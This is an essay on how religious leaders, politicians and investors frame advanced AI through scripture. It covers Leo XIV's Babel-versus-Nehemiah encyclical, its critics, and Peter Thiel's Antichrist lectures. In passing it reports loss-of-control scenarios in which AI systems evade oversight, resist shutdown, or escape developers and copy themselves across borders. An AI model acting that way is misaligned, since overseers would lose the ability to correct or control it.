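# Religious and Scriptural Language in Leaders' Statements about Advanced AI

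## What counts as religious language about AI, and who uses it

Religious language about artificial intelligence (AI) uses the stories, figures or concepts of a religious tradition to describe what AI is, where it is heading and what people should do about it. Popes, heads of government, technology executives, investors and pastors have used it in the 2020s, and they have drawn very different policy conclusions from it.

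Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, a formal papal teaching letter on AI titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. In its first sentence, quoted in English in The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’*, he writes that humanity faces a choice "either to construct a new Tower of Babel or to build the city" where people live together with God. On 22 September 2023, in *PM Netanyahu's Address to the UN General Assembly*, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, recalled how Moses set a blessing and a curse before Israel, and told the delegates that their handling of AI would help decide which of the two the world received. In September 2025 the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the data company Palantir, gave private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the final deceiver and opponent of Christ in Christian teaching. According to recordings that SpaceDaily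 described, Thiel said that in this century "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He gave as examples the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

These speakers are elites in the sense that office, money or a pulpit gives their words public weight, regardless of how much they know about AI or how many people agree with them. This definition excludes a good deal of religious talk, including anonymous rumours that may spread widely but that no legislator has to answer. *Slouching Toward Silicon Valley* (2026), an essay from the Catholic publisher Word on Fire, recalls social media stories from 2025 that the singer Taylor Swift and the football player Travis Kelce would be the parents of the Antichrist.

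### What a frame does

A speaker who brings Babel into a discussion of AI is framing it, a term to which communication researchers have given a fairly exact meaning. Robert Entman gave the standard account in a 1993 article, which a Danish journal later republished in translation as *Framing* (2015). To frame, he wrote, is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" (quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*), which means easier to notice, understand and remember. This lets a speaker define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. One sentence may do several of these things, and a whole speech may leave one of them out.

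Entman's example is American news coverage of foreign affairs during the Cold War. Journalists singled out certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems. They named Communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels' actions as atheist aggression, and presented American support for the other side as the solution. A reader could understand every fact in such a story and still never ask whether the war had local causes.

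In religious framing, a speaker presents an issue through religious stories, figures or concepts, making some causes, duties and remedies stand out over others. The framing is scriptural when the speaker relies on a particular sacred text.

The options a speaker leaves out matter as much as the ones the speaker includes. Entman observes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American political leaders tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. The news therefore presented two options, either immediate war or sanctions that would probably be followed by war. Journalists did not treat anything else as newsworthy, so other proposals won few supporters, and leaders felt no pressure to consider them. Scriptural framings of AI also often present two options. Leo offers Babel or the city of God, and Netanyahu offers a blessing or a curse. Most decisions about AI, such as how long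 to test a system before release, who tests it, and who pays when it fails, fall somewhere between these extremes.

People who apply the same Bible story to AI can still disagree about what to do. The Week's *AI* (2026), a digest of reactions to the encyclical, describes Leo's view that AI could serve growth and justice with the help of governments and institutions. It also quotes Matthew Walther, who objected in *The New York Times* that Leo had missed the point of his own parable, the Babel story in Genesis. Walther takes the moral of Babel to be "Don't build it!" and calls AI "unambiguously evil".

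### Doctrine, prophecy and figure of speech

Two speakers can also use the same passage to make quite different claims. For example, in chapter 13 of Revelation, the last book of the Bible, a monstrous beast rules the world and people worship a speaking image of it. The following three sentences about AI are invented.

"God forbids us to worship the work of our own hands, as Revelation 13 makes plain, so no Christian may treat an AI system as an oracle." This is **doctrine**, an argument from the text to a duty. The speaker must believe that the text has authority, that this is the right reading of it, and that consulting an AI system can amount to worship. The speaker doesn't need any view about the future, because the duty would apply in any century, however powerful or weak AI turned out to be. An opponent can dispute the reading or the application, and someone who gives the Bible no authority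 may still accept the conclusion for other reasons.

"The speaking image that John saw is the system these companies are building now." This is **prophecy**, a factual claim that the text describes current events. It also creates expectations about what happens next, because the chapter goes on to describe a mark without which nobody can buy or sell. Events can prove such claims wrong, and have done so many times. Word on Fire lists Nero, Muhammad, Martin Luther, Napoleon, Hitler and Mikhail Gorbachev among the figures people have identified as the Antichrist.

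"This model is a beast with seven heads, and the regulator has hired one man to watch it" is a **figure of speech**. The speaker borrows only the image to claim that the model is hard to supervise, and an atheist could make the same claim. The easiest test is substitution. The sentence would lose nothing if the Hydra of Greek myth replaced the beast, but the same swap would ruin either of the other two sentences.

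Real statements rarely fit neatly into one category. Netanyahu followed Moses with several hopes that each began with "Imagine", then joked that it all sounded like a John Lennon song, which suggests that he was taking images from wherever he found them. Yet he also called the choice that Moses offered timeless and universal, which goes beyond decoration. Thiel is harder to place. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he compared the secular slogan "one world or none" with the religious question "Antichrist or Armageddon" and said that the two are "somehow the same". If so, the religious version ought to be replaceable, as a figure of speech is. But *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a July 2026 essay that Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal First Things, refers to "our apocalyptic moment" as a fact about the present. Anyone who wants to argue with such a speaker first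 has to find out which kind of claim the speaker is making.

### The passages and the ideas around them

Two stories in Genesis, the first book of the Bible, are about human power. In Genesis 1:26-28, God makes human beings in his own image, blesses them, and tells them to fill the earth, subdue it and have dominion over its living creatures. Readers have long disagreed over whether dominion means mastery or a caretaker's responsibility. In Genesis 11:1-9, all people speak one language. They bake bricks and start building a city with a tower that will reach the heavens, to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. God says that nothing they plan will now be beyond them, so he confuses their speech and scatters them over the earth, and the building stops. God's concern about what a united humanity could go on to do helps explain why the story appeals to people worried about AI.

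A **covenant** is a binding agreement between God and a people, in which the people's conduct, not fate, determines whether they are blessed or cursed. Its fullest statement is in Deuteronomy, where Moses addresses the Israelites before they cross into the promised land. In chapter 11 he sets before them a blessing if they obey God's commands and a curse if they do not, and assigns the blessing to Mount Gerizim and the curse to Mount Ebal. In chapter 27 he tells the tribes to stand on the two mountains while priests call out curses and the people answer "Amen". In chapter 28 he promises rain, harvests and victory, then threatens drought, disease, defeat and exile at much greater length. In chapters 29 and 30 he renews the agreement, promises that even exiles may return if they repent, and urges the people to choose life.

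The book of Nehemiah is set after the exile. Like the Babel story, it describes a building project, but its builders divide the work and have to answer for how they treat one another. In chapters 2 to 6, Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, gets the king's permission to rebuild the ruined walls of Jerusalem. Families and guilds each repair a section. Neighbouring rulers mock and then threaten them, so the builders keep their weapons within reach. Partway through, Nehemiah makes the wealthy return the fields and interest they have taken from the poor. The people finish the wall in fifty-two days.

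**Civil religion** is the use of religious symbols by a state or its leaders to give the nation a shared purpose. The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau used the phrase in 1762, and the sociologist Robert Bellah applied it to American presidents' speeches in 1967. Leaders usually present their own country as the Israel of the biblical covenant. According to the online magazine Seen and Unseen, Britain's rulers cast Napoleon as the Antichrist during the wars against him, and Protestant Britain as the new Israel that would deliver Europe. This gave the country an enemy and a mission, and it served an establishment that feared upheaval at home.

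**Eschatology** is teaching about the end of history, judgement and what follows. Two New Testament letters that bear Paul's name matter most here. In 1 Thessalonians 5:3, destruction comes suddenly while people are talking of peace and safety. In 2 Thessalonians 2, a "man of lawlessness" will sit in God's temple and claim to be God, but something or someone holds him back for now. The letter does not identify this restrainer, called *katechon* in Greek. Tertullian, a Christian writer of around the year 200, took it to be the Roman Empire, and others have since proposed other powers. The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025), rejects the idea that Christians need a political protector of this sort and traces the concept to archaic, pre-Christian religion.

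The word "Antichrist" appears in neither letter. It comes from the short letters of John, which, as Word on Fire points out, apply it to anyone who denies that Jesus Christ came in the flesh. Later tradition combined this figure with Paul's man of lawlessness and the beast of Revelation. A speaker who invokes the Antichrist can therefore emphasize the deceiver, the tyrant or the heretic, depending on the argument.

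**Apocalyptic language** treats present events as signs or stages of a final crisis between good and evil. A believer can hold an eschatology without speaking this way. Thiel and Wolfe describe a medieval dispute on this point. Followers of the abbot Joachim of Fiore expected the Antichrist in 1260, while Thomas Aquinas held that nobody can determine how much time remains before the end. They also quote a warning from Gottlieb Söhngen, who taught the future Pope Benedict XVI: "Apocalyptic images are like a torrent of water that overflows the banks."

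Revelation is the main source of those images. In chapter 13, a beast with ten horns and seven heads rises from the sea and receives authority over every nation. A second beast deceives people with signs, has them make the speaking image, and forces everyone to take the mark that permits buying and selling, whose number is 666. In chapter 21, after the judgement, there is a new heaven and a new earth, God lives among human beings, death and mourning are over, and a holy city, the new Jerusalem, comes down from heaven. Because nobody on earth builds that city, Leo's opening sentence, with its call to build, needs more than Revelation 21 to support it.

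### The AI questions behind the language

Most of these speakers are talking about a future kind of AI. **Superintelligence** is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. In American politics, the word can now also mean AI in general, because President Donald Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" instead. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on a single agreement, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the AI Dialogue. **Alignment** is the effort to make AI systems act on the values and intentions that people want them to have. The problem arises because developers train these systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule.

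Researchers disagree about how badly advanced AI could turn out. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, and its advisory panel has representatives nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The report covers loss of control, in which AI systems evade oversight, pursue long-term plans and resist being shut down. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the report says experts' views on the likelihood of such scenarios vary widely. Scriptural language can hide this disagreement, because scriptural stories have known endings.

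The law is just as unsettled. In early December 2026, three rival bills on frontier AI (the most capable systems) were before the US Congress or in draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that any bill must also get past a president who prefers light regulation, which he welcomes as a check on heavy-handed rules. The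 president's administration has nonetheless told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

There is even less between states. Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that the two governments were discussing safeguards while Trump publicly rejected them. Two days later, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that they had agreed to hold another round of talks by November and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The agreement is not a treaty and does not limit what anyone may build.

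## Babel or Jerusalem: the popes on AI

Pope Francis wrote about AI before Leo XIV did, and relied on scripture much less. He devoted his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024 to *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*. He opened with Exodus 35, in which God fills a craftsman with the skill to make Israel's sanctuary, and so presented human inventiveness as a gift before discussing its dangers. Those dangers were not specifically religious, and included biased algorithms, surveillance and weapons that pick their own targets. Francis then asked states to agree on a binding treaty covering the development and use of AI, a proposal that doesn't follow from Exodus and that people could support without knowing the Bible.

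In June 2024 Francis became the first pope to address a summit of the G7 group of large advanced economies. He distinguished choosing from deciding. A machine chooses among options by fixed criteria or statistical inference, he told the leaders, whereas a person decides, and can weigh things that no criterion covers. His example was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The software predicts from records, but a prisoner may change unexpectedly. Francis concluded from this distinction that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, called him "the unexpected visionary" in the title of a paper that she discusses in Brookings' *The moral dimension of AI for work and workers*.

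In January 2025, two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, took up these themes in a long note, *Antiqua et Nova* ("ancient and new"). It starts from the claim that intelligence in its fullest sense includes conscience and an openness to truth, which no algorithm has. According to a commentary in Catholic Outlook, an Australian church publication, the note also covers education, health care, labour and war, warns against lethal autonomous weapons, and says several levels of society should share decisions about regulation. It contrasts AI, which can speak or seems to, with the idols mocked in Psalm 115, which have mouths but cannot speak, and refers readers to the speaking image in Revelation 13. The argument is a doctrinal one, that people must not put a thing they have made in God's place, and the note does not identify any AI system with the beast.

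Leo, elected in May 2025, is the first American pope and majored in mathematics. Mares (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on artificial intelligence is coming*, writes that he repeatedly raised AI in speeches and interviews during his first year. His papal name recalls Leo XIII, whose *Rerum Novarum* (1891) dealt with the condition of industrial workers and began modern Catholic social teaching, the Church's principles on society. Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and presented it in person ten days later (Holy See Press Office, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). An encyclical carries far more authority than a note from two departments. Stump, in *Babel versus Nehemiah*, counts more than 42,000 words and suspects that it will become the most AI-summarized document in the history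 of Catholic pronouncements.

The Bible stories in *Magnifica Humanitas* appear mostly in the introduction, under the heading "Two biblical images", and in the conclusion, under "The construction site of our time". The five chapters between them cover the history of social teaching; its principles; AI and power; truth, work and freedom; and war and peace. Leo relies mainly on four of the principles when he discusses AI. The **common good** means that institutions should serve the conditions in which everyone can flourish. **Solidarity** is a duty to treat other people's fate as one's own concern. **Subsidiarity** means that larger bodies should leave to smaller ones whatever the smaller ones can do properly. The **universal destination of goods** means that God intends the world's goods for everyone, so private ownership comes with obligations. A secular reader could accept all four in some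 form, though Leo grounds them in human dignity, and human dignity in the belief that God made people in his own image.

### Two building projects

In paragraphs 7 to 10, Leo explains the choice he offers in his opening sentence. He writes that the builders at Babel show "the limits of any effort that, however grandiose, arises from self-affirmation" and that they give up human dignity for efficiency. Del Brocco (2026), in *In 'Magnifica Humanitas,' Pope Leo proposes synodality to the whole world*, quotes the passage approvingly and takes Babel to represent concentration, self-sufficiency and technical mastery.

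Leo then turns to how Nehemiah ran the work. Nehemiah "did not impose solutions from above," Leo writes; he called the families together, gave each a section of wall, listened to their worries, coordinated them and dealt with opponents. According to The Pillar, Leo's lesson is that the city revives "not through the initiative of one man". Del Brocco's title uses the term synodality, the Catholic practice of bishops, clergy and lay people deliberating together, and Del Brocco thinks Leo is recommending something like it to everyone.

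Christian preachers have more often paired Babel with Pentecost, the day in Acts 2 when the apostles speak and the foreigners in the crowd each hear their own language. Pentecost reverses the confusion of tongues far more exactly than the rebuilding of Jerusalem's wall does. But people can't plan a Pentecost, while Nehemiah describes a building project with work crews and named sections. That suits a letter Leo wants engineers and governments to read, because they can also ask who is responsible for each part of an AI project.

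In paragraph 10 Leo moves from the ancient builders to the present and warns of a "Babel syndrome". By this he means "the idolatry of profit that sacrifices the weak", a uniformity that wipes out differences, and the pretence that one language, perhaps a digital one, could turn everything about a person into data and performance. The single language comes directly from Genesis 11, but the story there does not mention profit or harm to the weak.

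In *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw*, Polonetsky and Tene (2026), both specialists in privacy law and policy, retell a legend about the Tower of Babel from *Pirkei d'Rabbi Eliezer*, a medieval collection of rabbinic stories. The tower had grown so tall that carrying a brick to the top took a year. The builders sat down and wept when a brick fell, but carried on when a worker fell to his death. Polonetsky and Tene apply the story to paralegals, illustrators and office juniors whose employers treat them as costs to remove. The legend fits Leo's charge about dignity and efficiency better than the account in Genesis does.

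Leo wants people to build, unlike Matthew Walther, who took the moral of Babel to be that nobody should. The Order of the Holy Sepulchre's *Scegliamo la via di Neemia* quotes Leo's hope that AI can be a construction site "in which technical progress learns to serve human life". Leo adds that people should not fear AI. In this he agrees with Francis, who began from the craftsman in Exodus.

The substitution test for figures of speech partly shows how far Leo's argument depends on Babel. If he had written about Icarus instead, his warning against overreach would survive. He would lose the single language, which expresses much of his complaint about uniformity, although other stories could supply that too. The city where God and humanity live together has no such substitute. It is a doctrinal claim about what human history is for, and a reader who doesn't share it needs other grounds for accepting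 Leo's advice about AI.

### What Leo concludes, and on what grounds

Leo begins chapter three by describing what AI is. In paragraph 99, which The Tablet's *'The human person risks being reduced to a cog in a machine'* reproduces, he writes that these systems imitate some functions of human intelligence and are often faster than people, but have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know love or friendship from within. He adds that they have no conscience and cannot bear responsibility for what follows from their output. This is a claim about minds that does not rest on Genesis or Nehemiah, and some researchers dispute it.

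Cameron Berg, who runs an organization that studies AI consciousness, asked in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed whether the pope will owe AI an apology. In the part that TaxProf Blog's *WSJ* (2026) excerpts, Berg finds the Babel parallel "hard to miss" because a handful of companies are racing to build immensely powerful systems without public accountability. But Berg's question makes sense only if AI might have interests of its own, which paragraph 99 rules out. Even if Leo were wrong about this, his case for human responsibility would stand, because it needs only the weaker premise that AI systems cannot be held to account. Young children and animals, for example, have experiences but cannot answer for a bank's lending decisions or a missile strike.

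Leo argues in paragraph 104 that AI is not morally neutral. Ordinary examples challenge the opposing view that a system is like a hammer, good or bad only depending on how people use it. If a company trains a hiring system on its past decisions, and its managers used to pass over women, the system will tend to do the same, even for a manager who means well. Francis made a similar point in his peace message, and historians and philosophers of technology had made it decades before either pope. The argument here works without scripture, which adds nothing to it.

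Leo's most quoted policy advice is in paragraph 106. He writes that calling for prudence, rigorous evaluation and sometimes "a slower pace in adopting AI" does not mean opposing progress, but is "an exercise of responsible care for the human family". The ordinary argument for a slower pace is that some harms are hard to reverse and that institutions learn more slowly than companies ship products. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* also draws the slower pace from the Bible story, treating Jerusalem as a gradual community project that yields a better result than the tower. The biblical text gives that reading little support, since Nehemiah's people finish the wall in fifty-two days (Nehemiah 6:15). In the rabbinic legend, the tower takes a very long time to build. Leo's advice about pace therefore has to rest on prudence alone, which is enough to support it.

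In paragraph 107 Leo argues that alignment is not enough if a few people choose the morality. If a company solved the technical problem, so that its model followed a written statement of values in every conversation, a dozen employees could still set the moral defaults for hundreds of millions of users without anything malfunctioning. A democrat would object that this is illegitimate, and a Catholic could cite subsidiarity. The Babel story helps Leo's argument more here than anywhere else in chapter three, because its builders have one language and one plan. But somebody has to choose, because a developer that declines to write down any values will still release a model with tendencies of some kind.

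AI companies have made some attempt to let more people choose the principles their models follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. This partly answers Leo's complaint, but all the participants lived in one country, and the company still decided whether to use what they wrote.

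#### Disarming AI

In paragraph 110, Leo writes that AI must be "disarmed". He explains that this means ending monopolistic control over it, opening it to debate and returning it to "the plurality of human cultures and ways of life". He does not mean rejecting technology. His programme against concentrated economic power follows directly from the universal destination of goods, and secular advocates of competition law want some of the same things.

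When Leo XIV (2026) presented the encyclical, he compared AI to nuclear energy, which must also serve everyone, and asked for AI to be free of the thinking that makes it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". The comparison fits the hardware behind the most powerful models better than the models themselves. Governments can count warheads and inspect enrichment plants because uranium is scarce and the plants are large. Inspectors could count advanced chips and data centres for the same reasons. But a finished model is a file, and once someone has copied it, deleting one copy leaves the others usable.

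In the same address, Leo quoted 1 Thessalonians 5:6, in which Paul tells his readers to stay awake while others sleep. Paul is writing about the day of the Lord, and three verses earlier he gives the warning of sudden destruction described in the previous section. Leo leaves out that warning and uses the verse to call for vigilance, conscience and responsible decisions rather than to forecast disaster.

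He also means disarmament literally. An article in America Magazine (2026), the Jesuit review, interprets him as opposing any weapon in which AI pulls the trigger, from a drone that drops grenades to a system that guides a large missile. Leo discusses weapons in chapter five, in passages about the normalization of war, force without limits and the crisis of cooperation between states. His predecessors reached the same conclusion by ordinary moral reasoning, and Francis started from the difference between choosing and deciding. Paragraph 99 also supports that conclusion, because a system that cannot bear responsibility should not make a decision for which someone must answer.

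This conclusion also has the best-developed secular opposition. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine that feels neither fear nor anger might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Some defences, such as those against incoming missiles, already have to react faster than a person can. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow responded to the general case for autonomous weapons in 2007, arguing that when one commits an atrocity, there may be nobody a court could fairly blame. Neither argument depends on the Bible. Arkin's is about reducing deaths and Sparrow's is about accountability, so no amount of evidence about accuracy would settle Sparrow's point.

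#### Developers and the limits of being human

In paragraph 111 Leo appeals directly to the people who develop AI. Nehemiah's families illustrate their responsibility well, since each family answered for a stretch of wall that the neighbours could inspect. But the duty doesn't depend on scripture, because engineers accept responsibility for the bridges they build whatever their religion. An appeal to conscience may have limited effect when developers work for companies that are racing each other. Paragraph 111 therefore depends on paragraph 110, since even a conscientious engineer who works for a monopoly is still serving it.

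Chapter three also criticises transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to escape limits such as ageing, disease and eventually death. Posthumanists go further and question whether human beings should remain at the centre of things, or remain what they are. Leo defends human limits, then says that the authentic "more than human" is grace, the help that God freely gives. He closes the chapter with "two cities and two loves", a phrase from Augustine, the bishop and theologian who wrote around 420 that love of self built the earthly city and love of God the heavenly one. The builders of Babel, with their self-affirmation, belong to the earthly city.

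A secular reader can judge part of this argument on its merits. The philosopher Michael Sandel has argued, without relying on any creed, that a drive to perfect human beings damages our ability to accept life as a gift. Transhumanists reply that medicine has always fought human limits and that nobody wants smallpox back. But the claim that grace is the true way beyond the human condition depends on Christian belief. Of the conclusions in chapter three, it depends most on theology, and it rests more on Augustine and the doctrine of grace than on Genesis 11.

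### Leo on slowing down

Before the encyclical, some Catholics in the technology business hoped that Leo would not call for a halt to AI. Matthew Sanders, whose company Longbeard makes AI products for the Church, told Religion News Service that a pope who asked for a halt would "basically just be wasting his time". Sanders said that AI was a geopolitical contest between China and the United States, and that neither would stop. He thought that people needed leadership from the pope, and that fear would not provide it.

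In September 2026 several AI industry leaders called for a slowdown. Two Catholic specialists told Christian (2026), in *Experts*, that such calls were worth heeding. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, pointed out that Leo had been talking about a pause long before that month.

Taking questions on his flight home from France on 28 September, Leo said he was not "in panic mode" but that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*, 2026). He said he could still "sleep at night", but he cautioned against dismissing the warnings (The Dialog, *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real*, 2026). He also contradicted Donald Trump by saying that fears of AI going rogue were not "fake news" (ABC News, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*, 2026). On 30 October, he told AI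 researchers at the Vatican that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that would put ethical principles into practice (Newsday, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*, 2026).

These statements concern different things. In paragraph 106 Leo writes about *adopting* AI, which a hospital does more slowly if it waits a year before letting a system sort emergency patients. By an AI pause, most people mean a pause in development, such as a laboratory no longer training a larger model. The rogue systems that Leo discussed on the plane are mainly a problem of development, because a model can escape its developers' control before any hospital has bought it, and slower adoption would do little about that. If Leo takes the danger as seriously as he said in September, addressing it depends mainly on the institutions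 he asked for in October and on whether anyone gives them power over developers.

Sanders could point out that nobody has. The agreement between Washington and Beijing limits nothing, but the two rivals did agree to warn each other of accidents, which is slight evidence against the idea that rivalry makes all restraint pointless.

### Are Babel and Jerusalem really opposites?

In America Magazine, Cathleen Chopra-McGowan, who teaches Hebrew Bible at Santa Clara University, made the most detailed objection to Leo's use of scripture. She thinks he did not pick the parts of the two stories that matter most for AI. She accepts that he had to be selective, because an encyclical resembles a sermon and no sermon could cover all of Genesis 11.

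In her view, Leo treats Babel as the story of people who forget where their power comes from, but in Genesis the trouble is that their power is real, as God's remark in 11:6 shows. She places the verse in a pattern in the early chapters of Genesis. After Adam and Eve eat the forbidden fruit, God keeps immortality out of human reach, and at Babel he does the same with a unified language. He scatters the builders mainly to stop them from gathering too much power, and only partly, if at all, to punish their pride. She adds that a world with one language is easier to monitor, predict and control, which makes the story more relevant to AI than Leo allows.

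The two readings lead to different remedies. If pride is the problem, the builders need a change of heart, and humble people could safely build a very tall tower. If power is the problem, the remedy is to divide it, because even a humble, well-meaning company would have too much power if it controlled everyone's information. Leo's advice addresses both problems. His appeal to developers suits the story about pride, while his attack on monopoly in paragraph 110 and his worry about a few people choosing the morality suit the story about power. He could accept Chopra-McGowan's reading of Genesis and keep nearly all of his advice, with more stress on the structural parts. She herself thinks the neglected side of the story may deepen his concerns about AI.

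The Hebrew text partly supports both of them. The builders want to "make a name" for themselves, and a chapter later God promises to make Abraham's name great, which looks like a deliberate contrast between seizing fame and receiving it. That favours Leo, though God's stated reason for acting favours Chopra-McGowan. In a 2007 article in the *Journal of Biblical Literature*, the biblical scholar Theodore Hiebert rejected the usual reading of Genesis 11 as a story of pride and punishment. He argued that it explains how the world came to have many cultures even though people wanted to stay together as one. Hiebert's reading fits Leo's complaint about uniformity well, but not his complaint about arrogance.

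#### Nehemiah's other side

Chopra-McGowan's case against Leo's use of Nehemiah is stronger. In chapter 13, Nehemiah boasts that he beat men and pulled out their hair for marrying foreign women. She describes him as an administrator who manages imperial resources, organizes labour, enforces compliance and accumulates authority. She argues that holding him up as a model evokes the centralized control that Leo warns against.

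Leo's defenders can answer that he draws on chapters 2 to 6, where Nehemiah repairs the wall, and that the beatings come much later. Much in those chapters supports him. Chapter 3 is a long list of families, priests, goldsmiths and perfume-makers who each repaired a section of the wall. In chapter 5, Nehemiah forces rich lenders to make restitution, which comes close to a biblical rebuke of the "idolatry of profit".

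Even so, the answer is only partly convincing. Leo is right about how Nehemiah divided the labour, but he is too generous about how Nehemiah decided on the work. Nehemiah arrives in chapter 2 with letters from the Persian king and an armed escort. He inspects the ruins at night and tells no one his plan until afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the initiative did not come from one man. When the neighbouring leaders mock the work, he tells them that they have no share or right in Jerusalem, so the exclusion that disturbs Chopra-McGowan is there from the start of the building work.

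The wall has bothered other readers too. The theologian Matthew Shadle calls it "an ambivalent image" in the subtitle of *Build the Wall!* (2026), whose main title recalls the chant from Trump's rallies. Leo takes the wall as a metaphor for ethical limits on technology. Chopra-McGowan replies that walls divide as well as protect, and that whoever builds one also decides who belongs outside.

AI policy has many such cases. Suppose that a government allows only licensed companies to train the most powerful models. The licence keeps out reckless developers, but it also keeps out small firms and poorer countries that cannot afford to apply, so it may protect the monopolies that Leo wants to break up. He can avoid this difficulty by specifying who grants the licences and who can obtain one, which the image of the wall does not help him do.

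#### One language, or too many?

A different objection is that Leo has the technology wrong. *What the Pope's Encyclical Misses About Language*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, agrees with him in rejecting the pretence that one language could capture a person. But it argues that language models work across an enormous variety of languages and styles rather than imposing a single one, so that AI used well "combines the best of the Babel and Nehemiah stories".

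This objection answers the crudest version of the comparison, in which everyone ends up talking like a machine in English. Leo's charge is wider. He objects to turning people into data and performance, and a company can do that to its workers even if it operates in forty languages. Some evidence also suggests that AI can make writing more uniform. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported in *Science Advances* in 2024 that writers who took ideas from a language model produced short stories that readers rated more highly, but those stories resembled one another more than stories by writers who worked alone. One experiment with short stories proves little about whole cultures, but it shows how a tool could make people's work more alike without forcing anyone.

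Polonetsky and Tene accept much of Leo's comparison but use it to argue against one kind of remedy. They cite Nachmanides, the medieval commentator, who held that the builders defied God's original blessing to spread out and fill the earth. They also cite Jonathan Sacks, the former British chief rabbi, who read Babel as the Bible's first critique of empire. On this view God wanted many peoples and languages all along, so the scattering was not a curse. Leo would agree with them that the opposite is happening in AI, where two governments, about six companies and a handful of individuals hold most of the computing power, money and talent.

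But they also distrust a single global framework for AI with one, mostly Western, ethical vocabulary. They argue that different rules in India, Europe, Africa and the United States may be a safeguard. They recall a rule of the Sanhedrin, ancient Israel's high court, under which a unanimous guilty verdict in a capital case acquitted the defendant, because judges who all agreed had presumably stopped thinking. This argument makes both Francis's treaty and Leo's international institutions look more doubtful. Peter Thiel, who fears a world government in the name of safety, also objects to global control of AI, and later sections discuss his reasons.

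Polonetsky and Tene admit that plurality has a drawback. In one rabbinic story, a builder asks for an axe, his partner hands him a shovel, and the enraged builder attacks him. They compare this to a future in which AI systems design markets and institutions that no human can follow. People cannot govern or correct what they cannot understand, and having different rules in each country would not make these systems easier to understand.

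Leo can answer them with the principle of subsidiarity, which the Vatican departments had already applied to AI in *Antiqua et Nova*. Under this principle, an international body should handle only what smaller bodies cannot. No single country can deal with a model that escapes control and copies itself across borders, so that problem needs an international body. Whether a school in Kerala lets its pupils use a chatbot for homework should be decided locally.

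## Peter Thiel's argument that AI regulation could serve the Antichrist

Peter Thiel fears the kind of international institution that Leo XIV asks for. He argues that a body powerful enough to stop dangerous technology everywhere would be powerful enough to rule everyone, and he identifies such a ruler with the Antichrist. He has developed this idea over two decades in lectures, interviews and essays. Many of the talks were private, and journalists have sometimes cited one text for claims he made elsewhere.

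### What Thiel said, and where

Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, trace Thiel's project to July 2004, when he and Robert Hamerton-Kelly convened a conference at Stanford on politics and apocalypse. There Thiel presented "The Straussian Moment", an essay on the political meaning of the September 11 attacks. He lectured in Paris in 2023 on the katechon, the unnamed restrainer of 2 Thessalonians, and discussed it with the economist Tyler Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler in February 2024.

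Thiel gave his fullest public account in a two-part interview with Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank at Stanford. In the second part, recorded on 8 October 2024, Thiel equated "one world or none" with "Antichrist or Armageddon" and mentioned AI as one danger among several.

Thiel made accusations against named people a year later, in four off-the-record lectures in San Francisco. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures* (2025) explained beforehand that a nonprofit called the Acts 17 Collective was organizing them at the Commonwealth Club. They ran from 15 September to 6 October 2025. Somebody leaked recordings, and The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) reported that he had called critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

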